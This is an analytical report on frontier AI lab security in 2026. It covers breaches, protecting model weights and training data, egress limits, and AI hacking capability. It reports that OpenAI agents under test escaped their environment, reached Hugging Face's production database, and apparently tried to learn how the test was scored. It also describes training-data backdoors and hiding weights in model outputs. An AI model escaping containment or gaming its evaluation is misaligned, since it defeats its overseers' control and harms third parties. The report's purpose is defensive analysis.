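According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out. It announced this the next day. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, reported that the company was still investigating what it called an "unprecedented cyber incident". OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking ability with some of their usual safeguards switched off. According to ThreatDown, a security vendor, the agents escaped the test environment onto the open internet and reached Hugging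 Face's production database, which its live service depends on.

At first OpenAI thought the agents had been looking for the answers to their test. METR investigated independently and concluded in August that they seemed to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked. Either way, Hugging Face became a target because of another company's experiment. A risk estimate based on who might want to harm Hugging Face would have missed this.

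OpenAI has tightened access across its research systems and says it now regularly reviews the security of its internal tools. Three people told Reuters that it hadn't previously done this for tools such as its test environments, which employees often modified without checking the changes for security problems. According to The Indian Express, in August a senior executive also moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to work on security infrastructure.

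### Three days to OpenAI's code

On 25 July, three researchers from the security start-up Hacktron got into OpenAI's shared code repository as part of the company's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who find and report flaws. Plumb (2026) reports in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* that they started from a flaw in OpenAI's public discussion forum and reached the repository in less than 72 hours. They proposed one harmless change to the code to prove they had access, then stopped without reading the code or testing how much further they could go.

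The researchers had taken over employees' accounts for ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Staff can connect these accounts to their code, email and Slack, so one stolen account may give access to all of them. Plumb points out that a company should treat permission to read code separately from permission to change it. An intruder who can only read code may steal research methods, but one who can get changes accepted might sabotage a model.

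OpenAI fixed the problem within 14 hours of the report and paid $6,500, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools*. Hacktron announced the break-in on 18 September.

The operation took three people three days, or nine days' work, not counting any time they spent finding the first flaw. That is less than RAND's SL2 is supposed to stop, which is one professional working for several weeks. Hacktron had help from Anthropic's Claude models, which RAND couldn't have allowed for in 2024. RAND's levels also concern weights, and nobody knows whether the researchers could have reached those, because they stopped. But an operation of this size got into a repository with most of OpenAI's code, which suggests that the company's research methods were much less secure than it says its weights are.

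### A recorder in a meeting room

On 30 September OpenAI's security staff found a thumb-sized recorder behind a television in one of its San Francisco offices. Executives used the room for leadership meetings and briefings with government officials. National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* reports that investigators think someone put it there about two days earlier. They say surveillance footage shows an OpenAI engineer returning on 5 October to check behind the television, and that security staff found a similar device in his bag later that day. Federal agents arrested him on 9 October.

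The engineer is a Saudi national. According to a court filing cited by the Indian Express, he searched for information about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who had tried to recruit him for an AI venture. His lawyer denies any foreign plot. Prosecutors have not proved the allegations, and the authorities have not publicly established that a foreign government was involved or received any recording. OpenAI says it has no sign that he improperly accessed or took weights, source code or customer data, according to a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026).

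If the allegations are true, OpenAI caught this insider in days, while Google took 18 months to question Ding. But a recorder is a physical object that someone can find. Security staff have much less to notice when an employee copies files he is allowed to open or remembers what he hears in meetings.

### Anthropic's suppliers

In early October the start-up Cathedral, working through a bug bounty programme as Hacktron had, told Anthropic that it had broken into the company's systems. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Cathedral's human researchers failed for several days before its AI agents found a way in within 12 hours. Inc. Russia, summarising a Washington Post report, adds that the researchers had been attacking Anthropic's own software, while the agents got in through business programs from other companies. Anthropic's own defences may therefore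 have been stronger than its suppliers', though the comparison is less clear because the attackers also changed from people to AI agents.

Cathedral reached meeting transcripts, salary data, job offers and Slack messages in which staff discussed advanced models. Anthropic says the affected systems also held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners, but that Cathedral didn't reach source code, weights or customers' conversations with Claude. Anthropic's monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. It also switched off the affected services until the suppliers confirmed that they had fixed the flaws.

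The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the danger to national security and broke the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI start-up Cognition, reviewed the findings, called them serious and said Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better.

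### Two break-ins in a month at Fireworks AI

Fireworks AI runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that on 6 October the company discovered an intrusion by a well-known criminal group. The group had stolen account and billing information, along with credentials.

On 23 October criminals attacked an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The next day they reached those machines and got internal data, payment records, datasets and other AI-related material. Fireworks hired outside investigators and cancelled compromised credentials. It says the first intrusion affected a limited number of accounts and that it has notified the customers affected by each intrusion.

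Notion, which makes workplace software, was one of the affected customers. Fireworks told Notion about the incident on 2 November, nearly four weeks after discovering the first intrusion. Notion disconnected its systems from Fireworks and deleted the data it held there. On 6 November, Fireworks told Notion that the attackers might have reached data belonging to Notion's customers.

Criminals can make money from an AI company's credentials even if they don't want its research. Fireworks linked its breaches to a wider series of attacks in which criminals hijack a company's access to AI models and resell it, leaving the victim with the bill. Google's investigators have seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day. AI companies therefore have to expect ordinary criminals as well as spies.

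### How attackers got in and what they reached

The table lists the cases in order of date and leaves out distillation.

| Date | Company | What someone took or reached | Way in | Discovery and disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From May 2022 | Google | Designs and software for AI data centres | Employee | Google noticed after about 18 months; charges became public in March 2024 |
| March 2023 | Meta | LLaMA weights | Someone with an authorised copy | The leaker published the link |
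| 2023 | OpenAI | Messages with details of GPT-4 | Outside hacker | Public after more than a year |
| January 2024 | Mistral | Weights of an older model | Customer's employee | Mistral confirmed the leak within days |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Use of Mythos Preview | Contractor's access | Press reports the same month |
| July 2026 | Hugging Face | Production database | AI agents that OpenAI was testing | Disclosed three days after the attack; OpenAI identified its agents after a week |
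| July 2026 | OpenAI | Shared code repository | Researchers, through a supplier's software | Researchers reported it; public after eight weeks |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Possibly conversations in a meeting room | Employee, according to prosecutors | Staff found the recorder after about two days; charges became public two weeks later |
| By early October 2026 | Anthropic | Staff and sales data, internal messages | Researchers, through suppliers' software | Anthropic noticed some of the activity first; public in late October |
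| October 2026 | Fireworks AI | Billing data and credentials | Criminal group | Fireworks discovered it on 6 October |
| October 2026 | Fireworks AI | Customers' data and datasets | Criminals, through a cloud provider | Fireworks described it publicly on 9 November |

In six of the 11 cases, access came through someone outside the company, such as a customer, contractor or supplier. Verizon's figure for breaches involving a third party is similar, at 48 per cent. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the 11 cases are only those that became public.

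Research information has turned out to be much easier to reach than closed weights. People got at it, or allegedly tried to, through files at Google, messages at Anthropic, and messages, code and a meeting room at OpenAI. This fits RAND's view that research methods are harder to guard than weights. A lab could therefore keep its weights secure and still lose much of what it needs to stay ahead of a rival with plenty of chips.

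Hacktron's and Cathedral's quick success is weak evidence that any competent team can get into a frontier lab. Researchers who fail have little reason to announce it, so the public record would look much the same if dozens of other teams had tried and failed. Neither case tested whether an intruder could get from ordinary company systems to the model weights.

### What the lack of a known weight theft proves

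No theft of closed weights has been confirmed, but this is weak evidence that none has happened. If five labs each had a 10 per cent chance per year of losing their weights to an outsider, the chance of at least one theft in three years would be 79 per cent. If only one theft in four became public, there would still be a 68 per cent chance that the public had heard of none. These figures are invented, but one in four may be too high for espionage, because a spy can copy the weights without telling anyone.

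On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, the level on RAND's scale meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* says the newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter and that Reuters couldn't verify the report. The report agrees with earlier outside estimates. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* adds that Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied the labs' practices, thinks neither company is fully at SL3.

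In an August risk report, Anthropic said its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or against states using advanced methods. It also said it didn't believe any leading developer had reached the required level of protection.

States also have growing reasons to try. According to Gupta, US officials have disclosed that the two companies developed software able to break some of the encryption that protects financial systems and national security information. Officials said the risk was not immediate or widespread, but an intelligence agency would presumably want a model that could help it break encryption.

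No theft of model weights has come to light. This may be because leading states have found that published models and distillation meet most of their needs, or because they tried to steal weights and failed. They may also have succeeded and kept quiet, in which case any evidence would probably have to come from the lab's own logs, a defector or another country's spies.

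## How containment works for model weights and training data

Neither Hacktron's break-in nor Cathedral's tested how hard it is to get from a lab's ordinary systems to its model weights. Suppose an intruder has taken over a researcher's account, can read her messages and run programs as her, and wants to copy the lab's newest model.

Nevo and colleagues sort their 38 kinds of attack into nine categories and warn that a strong defence against one category doesn't make up for a weak defence against another. For example, a lab could stop every software attack and still lose the model to a bribed engineer.

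### From the researcher's account to the file

The easiest copy of a model's weights to steal is one that someone forgot to protect. A lab saves copies during training, makes more for testing and sends others to the data centres that serve its customers. Thiergart said in 2025 that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops. RAND advises labs to keep every copy on a small number of monitored systems. If each copy had an independent 2 per cent chance of being stolen per year (an invented figure), a lab with ten copies would have an 18 per cent chance of losing at least one in a year, compared with 6 per cent for a lab with three.

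Other companies hold some copies of the weights. Anthropic has promised to protect its weights from corporate spies, and a critical essay, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argues that this promise must cover spies at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic requires partners that run its models to have security measures equivalent to its own, including audit logs and protection against insiders, but it has less direct control over their staff than over its own.

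An intruder who can't find a stray copy of the weights can request access in the researcher's name. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a system that is meant to prevent this by requiring an employee who needs the weights to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically. A remote intruder doesn't have the key, but he could wait for the researcher to make a genuine request and then use her session. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues also requires one of the two people to be a specially vetted custodian, and it suggests splitting the secret that unlocks the weights so that neither person can unlock them alone. Two-person approval still fails if the second person approves every plausible request without checking it.

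In 2025 Anthropic excluded "sophisticated" insiders from the attackers it planned to stop, defining them as anyone who has, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. Its promise therefore covers a criminal who steals a researcher's account, but may not cover the researcher herself, even if she types the same commands.

Some of RAND's experts insisted that a lab can't secure its weights unless it cuts the number of people with access to the low tens, while others thought so large a cut was unnecessary or impractical. A lab can avoid part of this dispute by letting researchers use the model without being able to open the file that contains the weights. They send requests to a program that runs the model, measures what happens inside it or trains a modified version, and the program returns only the results. RAND expects this from SL3 upwards and says the program should be as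 simple as possible, because each extra feature could introduce a flaw.

Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping the weights in a separate zone, which they call a "weight enclave", with only the software that needs them. The lab must test and sign each program before it can run there, and nobody may write or change code interactively inside. Other research, including experiments that AI models design and run themselves, takes place outside the enclave on a larger network with no internet connection. An intruder with an ordinary researcher's account on that network could query the model, but would need a flaw in the enclave's boundary to reach the weights.

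### Weights in use

Encrypting the weights on disk protects them only until a machine decrypts them to run the model. On an ordinary server, someone who controls the main processor can then read them from memory.

*Confidential computing* is meant to prevent this. The weights stay encrypted until they are inside a protected area of the chip, and the rest of the machine can't read that area. Before the lab releases the weights to a chip, the chip proves cryptographically that it is genuine and is running approved software. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing would be a major improvement, though in mid-2024 it wasn't ready for everyday use with large models.

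Hardware protections on AI chips still had gaps in March 2026. Thiergart and colleagues found that Nvidia's Blackwell chips relied on the server's main processor to help isolate their memory and check their code. Chip makers also designed their protections without considering attackers who could physically tamper with the hardware.

Even a perfect chip could leak the weights through a series of permitted operations. Suppose one approved program copies a few numbers to check for errors, and another writes a few numbers to a log. Each is harmless alone, but an intruder who alternated them billions of times could copy out the model. Designers could make the chip accept operations only in an approved order, or combine many operations into one larger program and check it as a whole. Thiergart and colleagues don't yet know whether either method is practical for training and research.

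The table gives one example from each of RAND's nine categories. The controls come from RAND and the draft SL5 standard.

| Category | Example | Main control | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Exploiting an undiscovered flaw | Run only tested, signed programs near the weights | An approved program may contain a flaw |
| Stealing logins | Tricking a researcher | Security keys and two-person approval | The second person may not check |
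| Undermining the access system | A backdoor in the login software | Several independent layers of security, rising to eight at SL5 | Layers may share a flaw |
| Bypassing the main defences | Finding a less secure copy | Central storage with few copies | Staff may forget a copy |
| AI-specific attacks | Training a weaker copy on the model's answers | Limits on queries from each account | Experts are very unsure how well such measures work |
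| Unusual access to data | Picking up radio signals from the hardware | Shielded racks and rooms | Experts disagree about how much shielding a lab needs |
| Physical access | Tampering with a chip | Guards, inspections and tamper-resistant chips | Current chips lack full protection |
| Supply chain | A backdoor added in the factory | Inspect parts and test a sample of chips | A hardware backdoor could bypass the other controls |
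| Human intelligence | Bribing or threatening staff | Vetting, monitoring and two-person rules | A private company may not be able to vet staff well enough |

Nobody has yet built the sealed device RAND called for, which would run a large model without releasing its weights, much as existing hardware uses a signing key without releasing it. In 2024 RAND suggested that the most advanced measures might take about five years. In 2025 Thiergart said it was still unclear whether a lab at SL5 could run a model to answer requests at all.

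### The time it takes to copy a terabyte

Because model weights are large, a lab can also slow their theft with an *egress limit*, a cap on how much data can leave a protected system in a given time. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Dividing that by the connection speed gives the minimum time needed to copy it. The table also shows a copy compressed to a tenth of its size and a 1-gigabyte file of training data.

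| Limit | Whole model (1 TB) | Compressed model (100 GB) | Training file (1 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes | 8 seconds |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9 days | 22 hours | 13 minutes |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 9 days | 2.2 hours |

A bandwidth limit only delays theft, so it helps only if someone notices before the copying finishes. To make copying the whole model take 122 days, Mandiant's median dwell time for espionage, the lab would need a limit of about 0.76 Mbit/s. Unlike most intruders, though, someone stealing the model this way would have to send data steadily for months through a connection that the lab was watching.

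*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) warns that compression makes stealing weights more feasible. A thief may accept a slightly worse model, and he can use compression methods too slow for a company serving customers. The tenfold compression figure in the table is invented, but a lab that sets its limit by the size of its original file will overestimate how long a theft would take. The paper suggests making weights harder to compress and limiting transfers between the lab's own machines to slow an intruder assembling a copy inside the network.

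Limits on outgoing data are hardest to use on a public service because its normal output is so large. A service that sent a billion answers a day, averaging 1,000 bytes each, would send 1 terabyte a day, or about 93 Mbit/s. A limit on the whole service would therefore have to let out as much data as the entire model every day.

A lab has to limit how much data can leave the protected system by each path separately. If 1,000 servers share the work equally, each needs to send only 1 gigabyte a day. An intruder who took over one server and replaced all its answers with pieces of a 1,000-gigabyte model would need 1,000 days to steal it, and customers would complain long before that. If he took over all 1,000 servers, he would need one day. Other paths, such as those for backups and error reports, need limits too, or he will use them instead.

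*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) further suggests that no message should be allowed to leave a server unless it answers an incoming request, which would stop a compromised server from sending out data unprompted. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit, so that an intruder who controls the software can't raise it. They suggest removing a model's intermediate reasoning before its answer leaves the enclave, which would allow a lower limit. They haven't yet proposed a number, because it depends on the model's size and on who might attack.

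An intruder could also hide the weights in answers that look normal. A model often has several reasonable choices for its next word, and a compromised server could encode the weights in which word it picks. The lab can test whether each answer is one the model would have given without interference. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) tried such a test on four models. The test quickly caught attackers who didn't know the random numbers the model used to choose its words. Some attackers who did know them escaped detection for 250 responses, but only by sending a few hundredths of a bit per token (a word or piece of a word).

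If each token hides 0.03 bits and each answer has 250 tokens, the service's billion daily answers would leak a little under 1 gigabyte a day, and copying the model would take almost three years. But leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,500 tokens, or 34 answers. The check therefore offers real protection for weights but very little for passwords, keys or a short description of a research method.

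Anthropic began using egress limits in May 2025. It described the controls as "preliminary" and gave no figure for them. It said it expected to lower the limits until copying a model unnoticed became very difficult, even for an attacker who had broken into much of its network. The work had also required the company to find out what data was leaving its systems and why. OpenAI listed similar limits among its controls in 2026. Neither company has shown that its limits would stop a skilled attacker.

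RAND's experts disagreed about rate limits. Some called them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely hamper legitimate use. Both could be right about different systems, since a tight limit is practical for a research machine that returns a few charts a day but much less so for a service with millions of users. Network limits also don't stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building, so a lab needs physical searches and a rule against working alone near the weights.

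### Protecting data that many people have to read

Training data is harder to contain than model weights because many people and companies handle it. A lab may buy text from publishers, scrape more from the web, hire contractors to write and grade examples, and store the results with a cloud provider. Some of this data is personal or belongs to other companies. Training programs also have to read huge amounts of it unencrypted, so an alarm triggered by every bulk transfer would go off constantly during normal work.

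The size of the full collection offers some protection, but its most valuable part may be small. The table's 1-gigabyte file could hold a large set of expert-written answers, and it could be copied out in a little over two hours even under a 1 Mbit/s limit.

The lab can start with *data minimisation*, which means giving each contractor only the material they need, with names and account details removed. Deleting old data also helps, because an intruder can't steal files that no longer exist, but the lab has to delete the backups too and get its suppliers to delete their copies. Deletion doesn't remove what a model has already learned. A model can sometimes repeat passages from its training data, so anyone who has the weights may be able to recover part of a deleted file.

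Access logs are most useful when they distinguish access by programs from access by people. A training program may normally read 50 million documents in a night, but an employee who opens 50,000 by hand should have to explain why. The lab also needs its suppliers' logs, because a thief may get the data from a supplier, as happened to Fireworks AI, and never touch the lab's own network.

*Marked records* can reveal where a leak came from. The lab adds a few invented records to each contractor's copy of the data, using different ones for each. If one of them later appears on the internet, the lab knows whose copy leaked. If a thief publishes a random tenth of a copy containing five marked records, the lab has a 41 per cent chance of finding at least one. With 50 marked records, the chance is above 99 per cent. The method fails if the thief keeps the data to himself, or if he compares two contractors'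 copies and deletes every record that appears in only one.

### Changing data without stealing it

An intruder who can change training data may do more harm than one who copies it. The intruder could create a *backdoor* by adding documents that teach a model to behave normally until it sees a certain phrase and then do something the lab never intended. For example, a model might write sound software for most customers but insert a security flaw whenever the code belonged to a particular bank. Egress limits do not prevent this because nothing has to leave the lab. RAND left such data poisoning out of its list of 38 kinds of attack because the list covers only ways of stealing weights.

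An attacker may need only a few hundred documents to poison a model's training data. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added documents that paired a trigger phrase with meaningless text, so that a poisoned model would produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in a prompt. About 250 documents were enough at every size, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up about 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

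This result is worrying because people had often assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison. But the largest model tested was far smaller than a frontier model, and producing gibberish is a simple and fairly harmless behaviour. It isn't clear that 250 documents could plant a backdoor as subtle as the one in the bank example, or that such a backdoor would survive a lab's later training.

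Random checks are very unlikely to find a few poisoned documents in a large dataset. If a dataset has 100 million documents and 250 are poisoned, a team that reads 10,000 at random has about a 2.5 per cent chance of seeing one. To have a 95 per cent chance, it would need to read about 1.2 million. It would also have to recognise the document as poisoned, which may be difficult if the attacker has made it look ordinary.

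Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all outside data in a separate area until software has screened it, with people reviewing what the software flags. They admit the best current screening isn't good enough against sophisticated attackers. They therefore want labs to record which version of the software screened each piece of data, so that labs can screen it again when better software arrives.

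Signing a dataset lets a lab detect changes made after it approved the data. The lab calculates a short digital fingerprint of each file and signs the list of fingerprints. The training system recalculates the fingerprints before it uses the files, and even a one-letter change produces a mismatch. A signature can't show that the data was safe when the lab signed it. If an attacker posts poisoned pages on the public web and a lab collects them, the lab could sign them along with everything else.

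The lab can limit the damage by keeping good training records. These should list the files it used and their order, the code version, the settings, and copies of the model saved during training. If the lab later finds a poisoned file, it can use the records to identify which models were trained on it. The lab can also rerun a short stretch of training between two saved copies and check whether the result matches the second. The match may not be exact, because large groups of chips can add numbers in a slightly different order each time, so the lab could still miss very small changes. If the lab finds a poisoned model, it may have to retrain it from an earlier copy, which could cost millions of dollars.

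### After someone has copied the weights

The lab must first find out whether the theft has finished. At 1 Mbit/s, an intruder caught on day 40 has about 43 per cent of the file. A model with large parts missing probably won't work, so cutting the intruder off then prevents most of the harm. The lab should cancel the researcher's login and open sessions, close the path the intruder was using and check whether other accounts are sending data too. If the intruder took an encrypted copy without the key, the lab must protect that key above all, since the copy is useless without it.

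Reliable records of outgoing data, which the CIA lacked, would help here as well. If a lab knew from its records that at most 20 gigabytes had left without explanation, it could be fairly confident that it still had the only copy of a 1-terabyte model, unless a thief had compressed the model fiftyfold.

After an ordinary breach, a company can cancel stolen passwords and bank cards, so much of what the thief took loses its value. If an intruder has copied the whole model, changing passwords only keeps them from coming back.

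A lab can still reduce the harm after a model is stolen. It should tell the government quickly, because intelligence agencies have the best chance of finding out who has the model. The agencies would need to know what the model can do without its safeguards, so the lab should test this before any theft.

The lab can use its own copy of the model to search widely used programs for flaws that a thief could exploit with the stolen copy, and tell the programs' makers what to fix. Organisations need to install the fixes before the thief exploits the flaws, and WannaCry showed that many install them too slowly. The NSA knew which flaws its stolen tools exploited, but a stolen model can keep finding new ones, so fixing everything it could find today wouldn't be enough.

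Pursuing the thief works better against companies than against spies. A watermark in the weights might help the lab prove that a rival is selling a stolen model, and a court could order the rival to stop. If an intelligence agency uses the model in secret, the lab has nothing to sue over, and the agency's hackers can stay in countries that won't extradite them. Governments can respond with sanctions or by denying the thief more AI chips, but neither would recover the weights.

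### The cost to research

These controls slow down the people whose work makes the lab valuable. A researcher who can't edit code near the weights has to guess what went wrong, write a new test and wait for someone to approve it. At SL5, RAND would put security ahead of keeping a service running, so staff couldn't connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix an urgent fault. Moving large files between data centres on physical drives would also slow training, though Thiergart and colleagues speculate that some training could continue with one delivery a day.

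Protecting research methods is even more burdensome because so many people need to know them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a lab should divide its research into compartments and tell staff only what they need to know. To keep methods from the most capable states, the lab might also have to restrict remote work, travel and ordinary communication.

The working time a lab loses to a security control depends heavily on how many people the control affects. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers and a new rule takes half an hour of each researcher's eight-hour day. The lab loses the equivalent of about 62 full-time researchers. If a well-designed interface means that only 50 people need direct access to the weights, and the rule applies only to them, the lab loses the equivalent of about three. This is a strong argument for building good interfaces first, and RAND makes the same point about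 the dispute over access.

Anthropic has given a partial account of how it makes these choices. In May 2025, 5.2 per cent of its employees worked on security or closely related jobs, just above the bottom of the 5 to 10 per cent range it had expected to need. It required extra reviews for changes to its most sensitive code, but used Claude to help review routine changes and shorten engineers' waits. Anthropic said this improved security without significantly slowing its engineers, though it published no measurements. It also said it still had to reduce the number of "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. Teams with deadlines have good reason to ask for exceptions, but each exception gives an intruder another way to reach the weights.

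## Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

The breach rates that Cyentia and the British government measured come mostly from years when people did nearly all the work of attacking and defending. They are a guide to future rates only if the balance between attackers and defenders stays the same. AI is changing the work of both, because a model that can find a software flaw for an attacker can also find it for the software's maker.

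Small organisations' record may be an especially poor guide to their future risk. Meserole told Congress that targets with weak defences, such as small water companies and local governments, may not have been worth a skilled attacker's effort before. He expects that to change as attacks become easier to automate.

### How far models get on their own

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures hacking ability by the length of task a model can complete 80 per cent of the time, with length defined as the time a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a length of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length for the best models was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months,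 or nearly a sixfold increase each year.

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six of the longest tasks, which take an expert 8 to 12 hours, so these tasks can't be used to measure how much more it could do. The measurements are also rough, because AISI timed experts on only some tasks and estimated the times for the rest. AISI also limits how much text a model can process on each task, which makes the models look weaker than they are.

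AISI also builds simulated company networks, called ranges, for models to attack. One range, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32. A newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. But the network was small and weakly protected, and the models started with access to it.

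On 1 December AISI published results from a much harder range, a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way to break in (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). AISI had spent five months on it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never solved it. Twelve attempts is a small sample, but a model with a true success rate below 78 per cent would have less than a one in twenty chance of succeeding in all 12.

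The attacks were also cheap. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. RAND's weakest class of attacker has a budget of up to $1,000, enough for about six median runs of the newer model. But such an attacker couldn't have bought the version AISI tested, because its safeguards against hacking were switched off.

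That barrier may not last long. Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says models with published weights trail the best closed ones by four to six months. He expects them to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027.

OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for hacking, the top level in its safety rules. According to Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026), the researchers thought their findings supported that rating.

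It isn't clear whether progress has sped up or continued at the same pace. In June 2026 Meserole said the newest models were "on trend". He cited a forecast from early 2025 that the best score on a test of software engineering would reach 87 per cent a year later. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored around 80 per cent, and Mythos later scored 93. AISI's hacking tests suggest a faster rise, and although AISI specialises in testing these models, it underestimated them in its prediction about Zero Energy.

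### Networks with nobody defending them

Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an alarm. Its software lacked recent patches, and a Windows feature that protects stored logins was off. It also had no cloud services, real users or old equipment. At a real company, cloud security tools might make an attack harder, but users and old equipment would probably make it easier.

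A mistake in the setup also let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without a password. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI as calling this "a position of assumed compromise". The test therefore measures what a model can do after an intrusion better than it measures how easily the model can get in from outside. AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version.

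Haigh says the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Both can be true, since a model may have more skill than the test revealed and still fail against people who are watching for it.

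Monitoring could make a large difference, because a long attack by a person or a model gives defenders many chances to notice it. But they would have to act quickly. The fastest attack on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so an attack like it could finish overnight, before most staff arrived for work. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, the median intrusion went undiscovered for 14 days.

Attackers are already using AI on real networks, though mostly for ordinary attacks. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses and gained no new capabilities, but AI made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. This suggests that AI may first increase the number of ordinary intrusions.

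### What defenders have found and fixed

The best-documented example of AI helping defenders comes from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, quotes Mozilla's announcement that a search with Claude Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security bugs in one release. Mythos Preview later found 271 that Mozilla fixed in a single release.

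Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* rates 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. It also describes a bug from the wider effort that had been in the code for 20 years. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

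An attacker usually couldn't take over someone's computer with just one of the 180 high-severity bugs. Firefox runs each website's code in a *sandbox*, an isolated process with few permissions, so an attacker usually needs one bug to take control inside the sandbox and another to escape. Mozilla also doesn't check whether an attacker could use each bug in practice, because it would rather spend the time finding and fixing more.

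Some of Firefox's older defences held up. Researchers had previously escaped the sandbox by altering shared objects in the browser's main process, so Mozilla made those objects unchangeable by default. According to Mozilla's logs, the model repeatedly tried this kind of attack and failed. This one design change protected Firefox against a series of bugs, much as memory-safe languages do.

Other software makers have found it harder to keep up. Atkinson's *Security Stagflation* describes the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a 2025 competition for systems that find and repair flaws automatically. Seven systems searched more than 54 million lines of code and found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted. They also found 18 real flaws, but produced patches for only 11. A patch still needs testing and a release date, and users then have to install it.

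Atkinson, head of security at the Center for Internet Security, also discusses Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gives selected defenders access to Mythos. He cites a May 2026 report in which Anthropic said software makers had patched under 1 per cent of the flaws discovered. That figure may leave out Firefox, because Mozilla's 271 fixes alone would exceed 1 per cent unless more than 27,000 flaws had been discovered. It also dates from the project's first weeks, and many makers would have needed longer to release a fix.

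### A record number of published flaws

Software makers and researchers list known flaws in a public catalogue called CVE. In February 2026 FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, forecast about 59,427 new entries for the year, with a 90 per cent range of 30,012 to 117,673, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026). In June it raised the forecast to about 66,000, which is 37 per cent more than the 48,185 entries that Trend Micro's *Making sense of the vulnpocalypse* (2026) gives for 2025.

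APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), a summary of the update, says the number of CVEs is running more than 46 per cent above the original forecast. But 66,000 is only 11 per cent above 59,427. The 46 per cent figure probably comes from a separate set of monthly forecasts, which add up to 43,757 for the year in Gamblin's *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (2026).

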